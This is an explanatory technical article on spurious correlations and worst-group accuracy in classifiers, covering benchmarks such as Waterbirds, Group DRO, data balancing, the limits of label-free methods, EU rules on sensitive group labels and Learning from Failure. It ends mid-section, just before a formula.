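# Removing spurious correlations without group labels, and what adversarial optimisation costs

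## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. It learns from training examples marked with their correct class, called the label. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training examples but not in the setting where people will use the model. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that appear in scans from different hospitals, rather than on signs of the disease. The problem is also called shortcut learning, dataset bias or group robustness, among other names.

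The feature behind such a pattern, here the metal token, is called spurious. A core feature, such as the state of the lungs, predicts the label wherever people use the model. The training data doesn't mark which features are spurious and which are core. The token would remain a useful clue if every future scan came from the same hospitals in the same proportions, but it becomes a problem when the mix of hospitals changes.

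To measure the damage, researchers divide the data into groups. A group consists of the examples that share one class *y* and one value *a* of the spurious feature, so two classes and two feature values give four groups. The correlation holds in the majority groups and fails in the minority groups (some papers say bias-aligned and bias-conflicting), and a training example from a minority group is a counterexample. A model's worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst:

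$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here *n_g* is the number of evaluation examples in group *g*, and the indicator **1**[·] equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy pools all the examples, so failing completely on a small group lowers it only slightly.

### The Waterbirds example

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it to test Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group and needs a group label on every training example. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards) from landbirds.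 In the training set they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the resulting counts:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The four cells add up to 4,795, the size that Sagawa and colleagues report for the training set.

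A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for forest and "waterbird" for water, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%. It misclassifies all 240 counterexamples, so its accuracy is 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Recognising the birds perfectly would raise average accuracy by only five points.

The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so the background-only classifier would get half of it right. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, which brings the classifier's average accuracy back to 95%. Published average accuracies on Waterbirds usually use this weighting.

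### Why ordinary training picks up the easier feature

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the *n* training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse:

$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

The formula does not use group membership. If we rewrite the average as a sum over groups, each group's average loss has weight *n_g*/*n*. For waterbirds on land, that weight is 56/4,795, or 1.2%.

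The small weight is only part of the explanation, because a network that recognised the birds would have a lower loss than one that used the background alone. Large networks drive the loss almost to zero, and those that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On new Waterbirds images, their worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, against 97.3% on average. So these networks had fitted the rare training images, but often through details that did not carry over to new ones. A strong penalty on large parameters, which stops a network from fitting every image, lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%.

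The usual explanation for why networks learn the background before the bird is simplicity bias, their tendency to learn simple patterns in preference to complex ones, even when both predict the label equally well. Shah and colleagues demonstrated an extreme form in 2020, in an experiment that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image. Every network they trained used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change its predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not help. The 2026 work qualifies this result. It treats the top ranks of a network's spectrum as its most important features, and with this analysis finds networks that do respond to the photograph.

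In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of the effect for a two-layer network. Each input is a string of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The first two numbers fix the label through the exclusive-or rule y = −x₁x₂, which gives +1 when they differ, so neither carries any information about the label alone. A third number, x₃, corresponds to the background and equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts it in small steps to lower the loss on random batches of examples. They proved that by a certain step, as *d* grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority examples and to 0 on the minority ones. By then the network has been trained on roughly as much data as it would need to learn the exclusive-or rule if x₃ were absent.

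In the proof, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially fast at first. The network soon classifies the majority examples by a wide margin, and such examples produce very little gradient, so the exclusive-or feature stays suppressed. The theorem assumes a very strong correlation, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*, so counterexamples become vanishingly rare in high dimension. A fixed λ is closer to Waterbirds, where 5% of examples are counterexamples. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or rule as well but keeps the spurious feature.

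How much easier does the spurious feature have to be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a threshold for another simplified network, one that behaves almost linearly during training. The spurious feature grows faster in the early stages when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the correlation holds. At α = 0.95 the spurious feature needs to be about 11% stronger than the core feature; at α = 0.5 there is no correlation left and the condition cannot hold. "Strength" has an exact meaning in the model and only an intuitive one for photographs, so the formula is better as a guide to what matters than as a way to predict a particular network.

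More data can change which feature a network learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the total length is that of the rule plus that of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. A rule based on the background is short, but its list of exceptions grows with the dataset, while a longer rule for recognising birds only has to be encoded once. Past some number of examples, the bird rule gives the shorter total, and the networks in their semi-synthetic benchmark switched features in the order that this account predicts. The theory also describes cases where extra data does harm by making a complex but unreliable cue worth learning. If the training data contain no exceptions to the background rule, more of the same data cannot separate the two features, which can lead to what alignment researchers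 call goal misgeneralisation.

### The benchmarks

Most of the research on remedies uses Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the model classifies people in celebrity photographs as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious feature, since 94% of the blond people are women (*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, 2023). In MultiNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they appear disproportionately in contradictions. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity.

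The table combines the training counts from LaBonte and colleagues with ERM accuracies from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest training group | ERM average accuracy | ERM worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 95.6% | 47.2% |
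| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity | 92.6% | 57.4% |

The Waterbirds baseline here has a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%, but Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from the same architecture on the same images, with the same average accuracy of 97.3%. A new method's lead of a few points over a quoted baseline may therefore reflect only the choice of settings. Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, which most papers leave uncorrected. CivilComments has two versions, and scores on them are not comparable. The count above uses the version with four groups, while the accuracies, from Liu and colleagues, use the version with 16 overlapping groups. The usual vocabulary also fits CelebA poorly, since women who are not blond go against the correlation but are the largest group, with 71,629 images.

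### The same failure in vision-language models

All four benchmarks test a model trained on one skewed dataset for one task. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images, learn from far more varied data, which might make them less reliant on spurious correlations. To test this, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong. GPT-4o itself then attributed 1,717 of those errors to a spurious feature, and human annotators confirmed 194.

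For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten synthetic images with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. In a question about the weather, for instance, an umbrella may lead a model to answer "rainy" even when the sky is visibly sunny, so ten sunny scenes have umbrellas and ten do not. The researchers kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. That left 124 questions, each with a different spurious correlation.

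Random guessing would score 40.7% on these questions. All fifteen models that Yang and colleagues tested scored lower, the best at 37.9%, and each scored between 35 and 67 points higher on ordinary questions from the same sources. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 85.5% on ordinary questions, 50.0% on the synthetic images with the spurious feature and 29.0% on the original 124. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little, because its mistakes were used to select the questions. The selection also means that these scores can't be read as failure rates in normal use, because the 124 questions are 0.2% of the starting pool. The results do establish that the failures exist, that models from different companies share them, and that for each question at least one model did much worse when the spurious feature was added. All fifteen models date from before mid-2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation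 of models.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. A prompt that warned of spurious features did more, raising GPT-4o from 16.1% to 41.9% in a separate run, about the level of chance. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained two open models on some of the correlations and tested them on others that the fine-tuning had not covered:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, spurious questions | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, spurious questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions |
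|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original spurious questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with the spurious feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary, mixed | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene, and that ordinary accuracy fell because some of it had come from shortcuts. But the tempting answer is nearly always wrong in the synthetic training images, so the models may instead have learned to avoid it, which would be a new spurious correlation. That would also explain the loss on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. The mixed data should weaken such a rule, and most of the gain remains there, which supports the first explanation but doesn't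 settle the question. Each test split held only about 25 of the original questions, so one answer changes the score by about four points.

### Three levels of supervision

The fine-tuning used examples that people had already checked for a spurious feature. Methods for removing spurious correlations differ a good deal in how much of this information they require. Researchers can use it in training, or when they compare models on a separate validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

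Some methods, such as Group DRO, need a group label on every training example. Training-label-free methods train without group labels but need them on the validation set to pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy. Fully label-free methods use no group labels at any stage.

Many papers describe a method as working "without group labels" when it only avoids them in training. LaBonte and colleagues, for instance, count Just Train Twice among the methods adapted to work without group annotations, although Liu and colleagues, who designed it, say it needs them for validation. Nearly all methods in this literature use group labels for validation. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* tunes on validation worst-group accuracy, "following all other group robustness methods". Using these labels can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice, which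 trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, reached 86.7% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with group labels, and 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy.

The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually favourable for tuning. Its 1,199 images are split evenly between backgrounds within each class, so it has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to get stable comparisons between methods, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. Someone starting from a real dataset would normally have a skewed validation set, and would have to know what the spurious feature was before adding any group labels.

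## What group labels supply and why they are usually missing

If every training example has a group label, a training procedure can compute each group's loss separately and put more weight on the groups with high loss, which ERM cannot do.

### Group DRO

Group DRO is short for group distributionally robust optimisation. Sagawa and colleagues replaced ERM's average loss with the average loss of whichever of the *m* groups does worst:

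$$\hat{\theta}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises a model's worst loss over a set of data distributions it might meet. Many earlier versions used every distribution within some distance of the training data, which includes implausible ones and can make the model too pessimistic. Group DRO considers only mixtures of the groups. The worst mixture always consists of a single group, so the formula needs only a maximum over groups.

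To train on small batches, the algorithm uses an equivalent form in which each group has a weight *q_g*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_{g} q_g=1$$

Here *L_g* is the average loss of group *g*. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group *g* at random, then an example from it, and compute the example's loss ℓ under the current parameters.
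2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the parameters, scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. It multiplies that group's weight by e^0.2, giving 0.305, and then divides all four weights by their sum, which leaves that group at 0.289 and the other three at 0.237 each. A group keeps gaining weight as long as its loss stays above the others', so its examples move the parameters further at each step.

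The weights move to raise the same loss that the parameters move to lower, which makes Group DRO a form of adversarial optimisation. Its adversary is very small, with one number per group, and costs almost nothing to run: Sagawa and colleagues measured less than a 5% difference in running time from ordinary stochastic gradient descent over the same number of epochs (passes through the data). Adversarially reweighted learning, by contrast, has a second network choose the weights, and does without group labels. An earlier algorithm for Group DRO picked out the single worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For their gradual version they proved that after *T* steps the expected error is at most

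$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

where the three *B* terms are limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The proof assumes a convex loss, one with no separate valleys for the optimiser to get stuck in, and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

If a network fits every training image, the loss is close to zero for every group, including the worst. The network is then near the optimum for both ERM and Group DRO, so the group weights have almost no effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting the training data too closely. They tried an ℓ₂ penalty on the parameters, up to 10,000 times the usual strength, and early stopping, which for the image datasets meant training for a single epoch. The table gives their worst-group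 accuracies on the test images.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A regularised network can't fit all its training data. With ERM, it loses accuracy on the rare groups. Group DRO keeps accuracy more even across groups, and regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of the worst group's gain in training carries over to new images. Under standard regularisation, Sagawa and colleagues report figures that put Group DRO 17 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds, although they write that it brought no improvement. It brought none on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI (66.4% against 65.7%).

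The kind of regularisation matters too. On MultiNLI, none of the seven stronger ℓ₂ penalties tested helped, whereas stopping after three epochs raised Group DRO to 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

Small groups also overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where *n_g* is the number of training examples in the group. The best value of *C* was 2, which adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

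### Balancing the groups instead

Much simpler methods use the same labels. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared Group DRO with normal training on data balanced in two ways, both of which stop the background in Waterbirds from predicting the class. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws from each group equally often, so a given waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as a given landbird on land.

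They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The accuracies below are again for the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
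| Class reweighting (no group labels in training) | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO has the best mean, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, while subsampling averages 82.2% and takes about an eighth of the time per epoch. ERM reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, 25 points more than Sagawa and colleagues got with standard settings. A thorough search over settings, guided by group labels, therefore accounts for more of the improvement on Waterbirds than any training method does.

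MultiNLI is different because negation words appear in only 7% of its sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too severe for such a mild correlation, since it discards or neglects most of the data, while Group DRO can adjust its weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that reweighting reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM, which they attribute to overemphasis on the rare group. They also constructed a small non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to the solution that Group DRO finds. Suitable weights do exist for convex losses, but computing them is as hard as solving the original optimisation problem.

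Reweighting depends on regularisation for much the same reason as Group DRO. A linear classifier trained without regularisation on separable data converges to the boundary with the widest margin, and this boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights. Subsampling can remove some of those examples and so move the boundary. Idrissi and colleagues found similar behaviour in deep networks. When they considered only weakly regularised models, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling.

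*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for why discarding 95% of a dataset can help. It analyses the widest-margin classifier when the noise in the data has heavy tails, so that extreme examples are fairly common. A large group then contains more extreme examples than a small one, and these pull the boundary towards the spurious feature. Making the groups equal in size removes the imbalance. The analysis covers linear classifiers, so it is only a suggestive explanation for deep networks.

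### Why the labels are missing

All of these methods assume that someone has labelled the groups, which Ye and colleagues call a "strong assumption". The benchmarks make this assumption look weaker than it is because their group labels were easy to obtain. Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of each Waterbirds image because they had added it themselves, and they found negation in MultiNLI by searching for four words. CelebA came with facial attributes annotated.

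On other data, someone has to inspect the examples. At five seconds per image, labelling the CelebA training set would take about 226 hours. Labelling a random sample takes less time but finds few counterexamples. In Waterbirds, only about one image in 86 shows a waterbird on land. Deep Feature Reweighting reduces the labelling work by refitting only the last layer of a trained network on a smaller, group-balanced set.

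The annotator also has to know what to look for. As *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* points out, people rarely know in advance which spurious features a dataset contains. Nobody would have thought to label metal tokens in chest X-rays before finding out that a network relied on them. But the labels need not be exact. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a close stand-in for gender in these photographs, so the result mainly supports using approximate labels for features that someone already suspects.

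Some features, such as the brightness of a scan or the age of a patient, vary continuously, so group labels require a cut-off. If a developer divides scans into "dark" and "bright", brightness can still predict the disease within each group, and balancing the two groups leaves that part of the correlation in place. Finer divisions leave less of the correlation but produce more groups with fewer scans in each.

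The number of groups grows fastest when there are several spurious features. With *C* classes and *k* features of two values each, there are

$$m = C\cdot 2^{k}$$

groups. The lipstick experiment had two classes and five attributes, so 64 groups. CivilComments records whether a comment mentions each of eight identities, which gives 512 combinations with the class, or about 525 training comments per combination if they were spread evenly. Ten features and two classes would give 2,048 groups, about two Waterbirds images for each. Subsampling then has almost nothing left to train on, and a single empty group reduces the balanced set to zero. The guarantee for Group DRO also weakens, because its error bound grows with *m*: going from 4 groups to 64 requires at least 256 times as many steps for the same bound.

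Neither version of CivilComments uses all these combinations. The four-group version records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, and the other has one group for each identity and class. Both keep the groups large, but neither has a separate group for comments that mention two particular identities, so a model could fail on those comments without changing the reported score.

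### What European law allows

Sometimes the spurious feature is known and easy to record, but the law restricts recording it. Article 9(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, together with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions, including the person's explicit consent.

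How much Article 9 of the GDPR matters depends on the dataset. It does not list gender or age, so the CelebA groups would fall outside it, although the rest of the GDPR still applies to photographs of identifiable people. A label recording that an online comment mentions Muslims describes the text and need not reveal the writer's religion. But a hospital checking whether a diagnostic model uses ethnicity as a shortcut would have to record each patient's ethnicity, which Article 9 covers directly.

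The EU's AI Act contains a separate permission for correcting bias. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*, it originally applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly, the companies that develop or market them), and only where the processing was strictly necessary. Amendments have since extended it, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that they came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the permission now also covers providers of other AI systems and the organisations that use those systems (deployers), under strict safeguards. The processing must still be strictly necessary.

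The safeguards in the Commission's proposal would require a developer to show that other data could not reasonably serve the purpose, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete them once the work on bias was finished, as Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* explains. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for a narrower rule, covering only cases where the harm from bias is sufficiently serious. A companion proposal would change the GDPR itself but is not yet law, according to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a collection of coverage by the German news site netzpolitik.org.

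European law does not rule out sensitive group labels, but a developer has to justify them. Better label-free methods could make this harder, because a developer will struggle to argue that recording people's ethnicity for training was strictly necessary if another method removes the bias equally well without it. Checking that the method has worked still requires accuracy figures by ethnicity, so labelling a small test set is easier to justify than labelling all the training data.

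### Why training data alone cannot identify the spurious feature

A method that inferred the groups from the data would avoid the practical obstacles of cost and law, but the data may not determine which feature is spurious, even in principle. Suppose someone removes the 240 counterexamples from the Waterbirds training set. In the remaining 4,555 images, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The tasks of naming the bird and naming the background then have the same training images and the same labels, apart from what the two classes are called. A training procedure that starts from the same random seed will therefore produce the same classifier for both tasks.

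On a counterexample, though, the two tasks have opposite answers, so the classifier's accuracies on the two tasks must add up to 100%. If it gets 90% of the birds right, it gets 10% of the backgrounds right. Any method that raises accuracy on counterexamples in the bird task therefore lowers it by the same amount in the background task.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. The argument has three premises:

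1. A method without group labels or similar information receives only the inputs and their classes.
2. Whether a feature is core depends on the process that generated the data, in particular on whether the feature's relation to the class stays the same when circumstances change.
3. Different processes can generate the same training data and disagree about which feature is core.

The method therefore returns the same model whichever process is real, and that model relies on the wrong feature under at least one of them. To do better, the method needs either more information or an assumption about which processes are likely.

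The third premise is the one to examine. It clearly holds when two features predict the class equally well, as in the reduced Waterbirds set, but one might hope to tell them apart when one predicts better. Lin and colleagues give an example in which this doesn't help. Translated into birds and backgrounds, their training data have the following composition:

| Which features match the label | Share of examples |
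|---|---|
| Bird and background | 63.75% |
| Bird only | 11.25% |
| Background only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

The bird matches the label in 75% of examples and the background matches it in 85%. Two different processes could produce exactly this table. In the first, the labels follow the bird but 25% of them are wrong, and the images come from two equally large sources, in which the background matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. In the second, the labels follow the background but 15% of them are wrong, and the bird matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. A model should rely on the bird, the weaker feature, under the first process and on the background under the second.

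A record of which source each image came from would show which feature is core, because the core feature's match rate is the same in both sources. With group labels, the person who chooses what to annotate decides which feature is spurious, and the algorithm does not test that choice. If an annotator records the backgrounds and a developer balances the groups, the background's match rate falls to 50% and the bird's stays at 75%. If the annotator records the birds instead, the same balancing leaves the background's match rate at 85% and makes the bird useless for predicting the label.

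The argument also applies to the complete Waterbirds set, even though the bird predicts every label (mislabelled images aside) and the background only 95% of them. Choosing the bird for that reason assumes that the feature that is always right is the one to rely on. If one hospital stamped every scan that showed pneumonia, the stamp would be a perfect predictor in that hospital's data and useless elsewhere. The theorem of Lin and colleagues covers such cases too. Whenever the spurious features have some relation to the label, the same data could have come from another process in which some of those features are core.

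### Swapping the roles in an experiment

Lin and colleagues tested the argument with coloured handwritten digits. In CMNIST, an existing benchmark, the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is spurious. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, in which colour is core and shape is spurious. In both test sets the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relies on it scores about 10%.

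The study compared four methods, including the following three. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is given the source of each example and looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every source. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) tries to infer the sources from the behaviour of a model trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one model to rely on easy features and a second with extra weight on the examples the first gets wrong.

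| Method | Sources given? | CMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the core feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM did well on both CMNIST and MCOLOR. EIIL matched it on CMNIST without the source labels, but fell to 17.8%, far below ERM, on MCOLOR, where the roles of colour and shape are reversed. EIIL treats whatever the ordinary model has learned as spurious, and the ordinary model learns colour on both datasets. This is correct on CMNIST, but on MCOLOR colour is the feature the model should use, and EIIL discards it in favour of shape.

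Source labels differ from group labels and are often easier to get. Lin and colleagues propose a method that infers the sources from information many datasets already contain, such as the time or place of a recording. They prove that this identifies the core features if the extra information meets certain conditions, which a developer would have to check or assume.

### How far a practical assumption can go

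Defenders of label-free methods can accept the theorem but reply that it matters little in practice, because it covers every process that could have produced the data, while a practitioner needs a method that works for the likely ones. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and in many known cases the simple feature was the spurious one. In those cases, a method that assumes the spurious feature is learned first will find the right examples to emphasise. Lin and colleagues themselves think such assumptions explain why label-free methods do well on the usual benchmarks.

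The assumption that the easily learned feature is the spurious one is more likely to hold where people apply these methods than across all possible datasets. People mostly turn to these methods after ordinary training has failed somewhere, and it probably wouldn't have failed if the easily learned feature had been the core one. But to notice the failure, someone must have seen the model get counterexamples wrong, which already supplies some of the information that group labels contain.

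MCOLOR is an artificial case where the assumption is false, but its conditions are not unusual. The core feature was easy to learn, the spurious feature was harder, and some labels were wrong. A model that sorts ripe from unripe tomatoes could meet all three conditions, with colour as the easy core feature and the shape of one farm's variety as the spurious one. A colour-based model's errors would then include many mislabelled examples, and giving them extra weight would train a second model to rely less on colour. A developer with a group-labelled validation set would see worst-group accuracy drop and could go back to ERM. Without that set, the developer might see only a small drop in average accuracy on held-out data from the same farms, since shape still predicts ripeness there.

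## Finding minority examples from a model's own errors

A classifier that used only the background in Waterbirds would misclassify the 240 counterexamples and nothing else, so its errors would identify the minority examples without any background labels. Many methods that train without group labels rely on this idea. They train an identifier model whose predictions should follow the spurious feature, then train the final model with extra weight on the identifier's errors. These methods all depend on the easily learned feature being the spurious one, which no one can verify from the training data.

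Real identifiers follow the spurious feature imperfectly, and Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out how much this matters. Suppose the correlation holds in a fraction ρ of the examples, and the identifier's prediction departs from the spurious feature with probability ε. It then misclassifies a fraction ε of the majority examples and 1 − ε of the minority ones, so the minority share of its errors is

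$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the share is 100% for a perfect identifier, 72% at ε = 0.02, 50% at ε = 0.05 and 32% at ε = 0.10. It falls quickly as ε rises because there are 19 majority examples for every minority one.

An identifier can also fit the training data too well. A large network trained to convergence fits nearly every training image, including the counterexamples, so it makes almost no errors that could be used to find them. Designers therefore have to stop the identifier from learning the counterexamples, or measure something other than its errors.

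### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first trained a network to name coloured digits. Each of the ten digits had its own usual colour, and 99% of the training images followed this pattern. On test images where colour carried no information about the digit, the network scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained on data without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, making the digit the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%. The correlation did harm only when the spurious feature was the easier one to learn.

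In the harmful case, the loss on majority examples fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on counterexamples rose before it began to fall. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) describes the same asymmetry in medical images. A network trained to recognise pneumonia quickly learned which source each X-ray came from, but a network trained to recognise the source showed almost no sign of learning the patient's condition.

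Learning from Failure turns this difference in timing into weights by training a biased and a debiased network side by side. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already gets right.
3. Compare the two networks' losses on each example to give the example a weight.
4. Update the debiased network with the ordinary loss multiplied by that weight.

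The ordinary loss is cross-entropy (CE), −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. The biased network uses generalised cross-entropy (GCE) instead:

$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{GCE}=p^{\,q}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{CE}$$

The setting *q* lies between 0 and 1, and GCE approaches ordinary cross-entropy as *q* goes to 0. Under cross-entropy, the gradient at the network's output for the correct class has size 1 − *p*, so a counterexample with *p* = 0.01 has a gradient about ten times as large as an image with *p* = 0.9 (0.99 against 0.10). With *q* = 0.5, GCE multiplies these gradients by 0.1 and 0.95 respectively, which makes them almost equal. The counterexamples' gradients are then too small to make up for how few counterexamples there are, and the biased network keeps the rule it learned first.

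Nam and colleagues call the weight for the debiased network relative difficulty:

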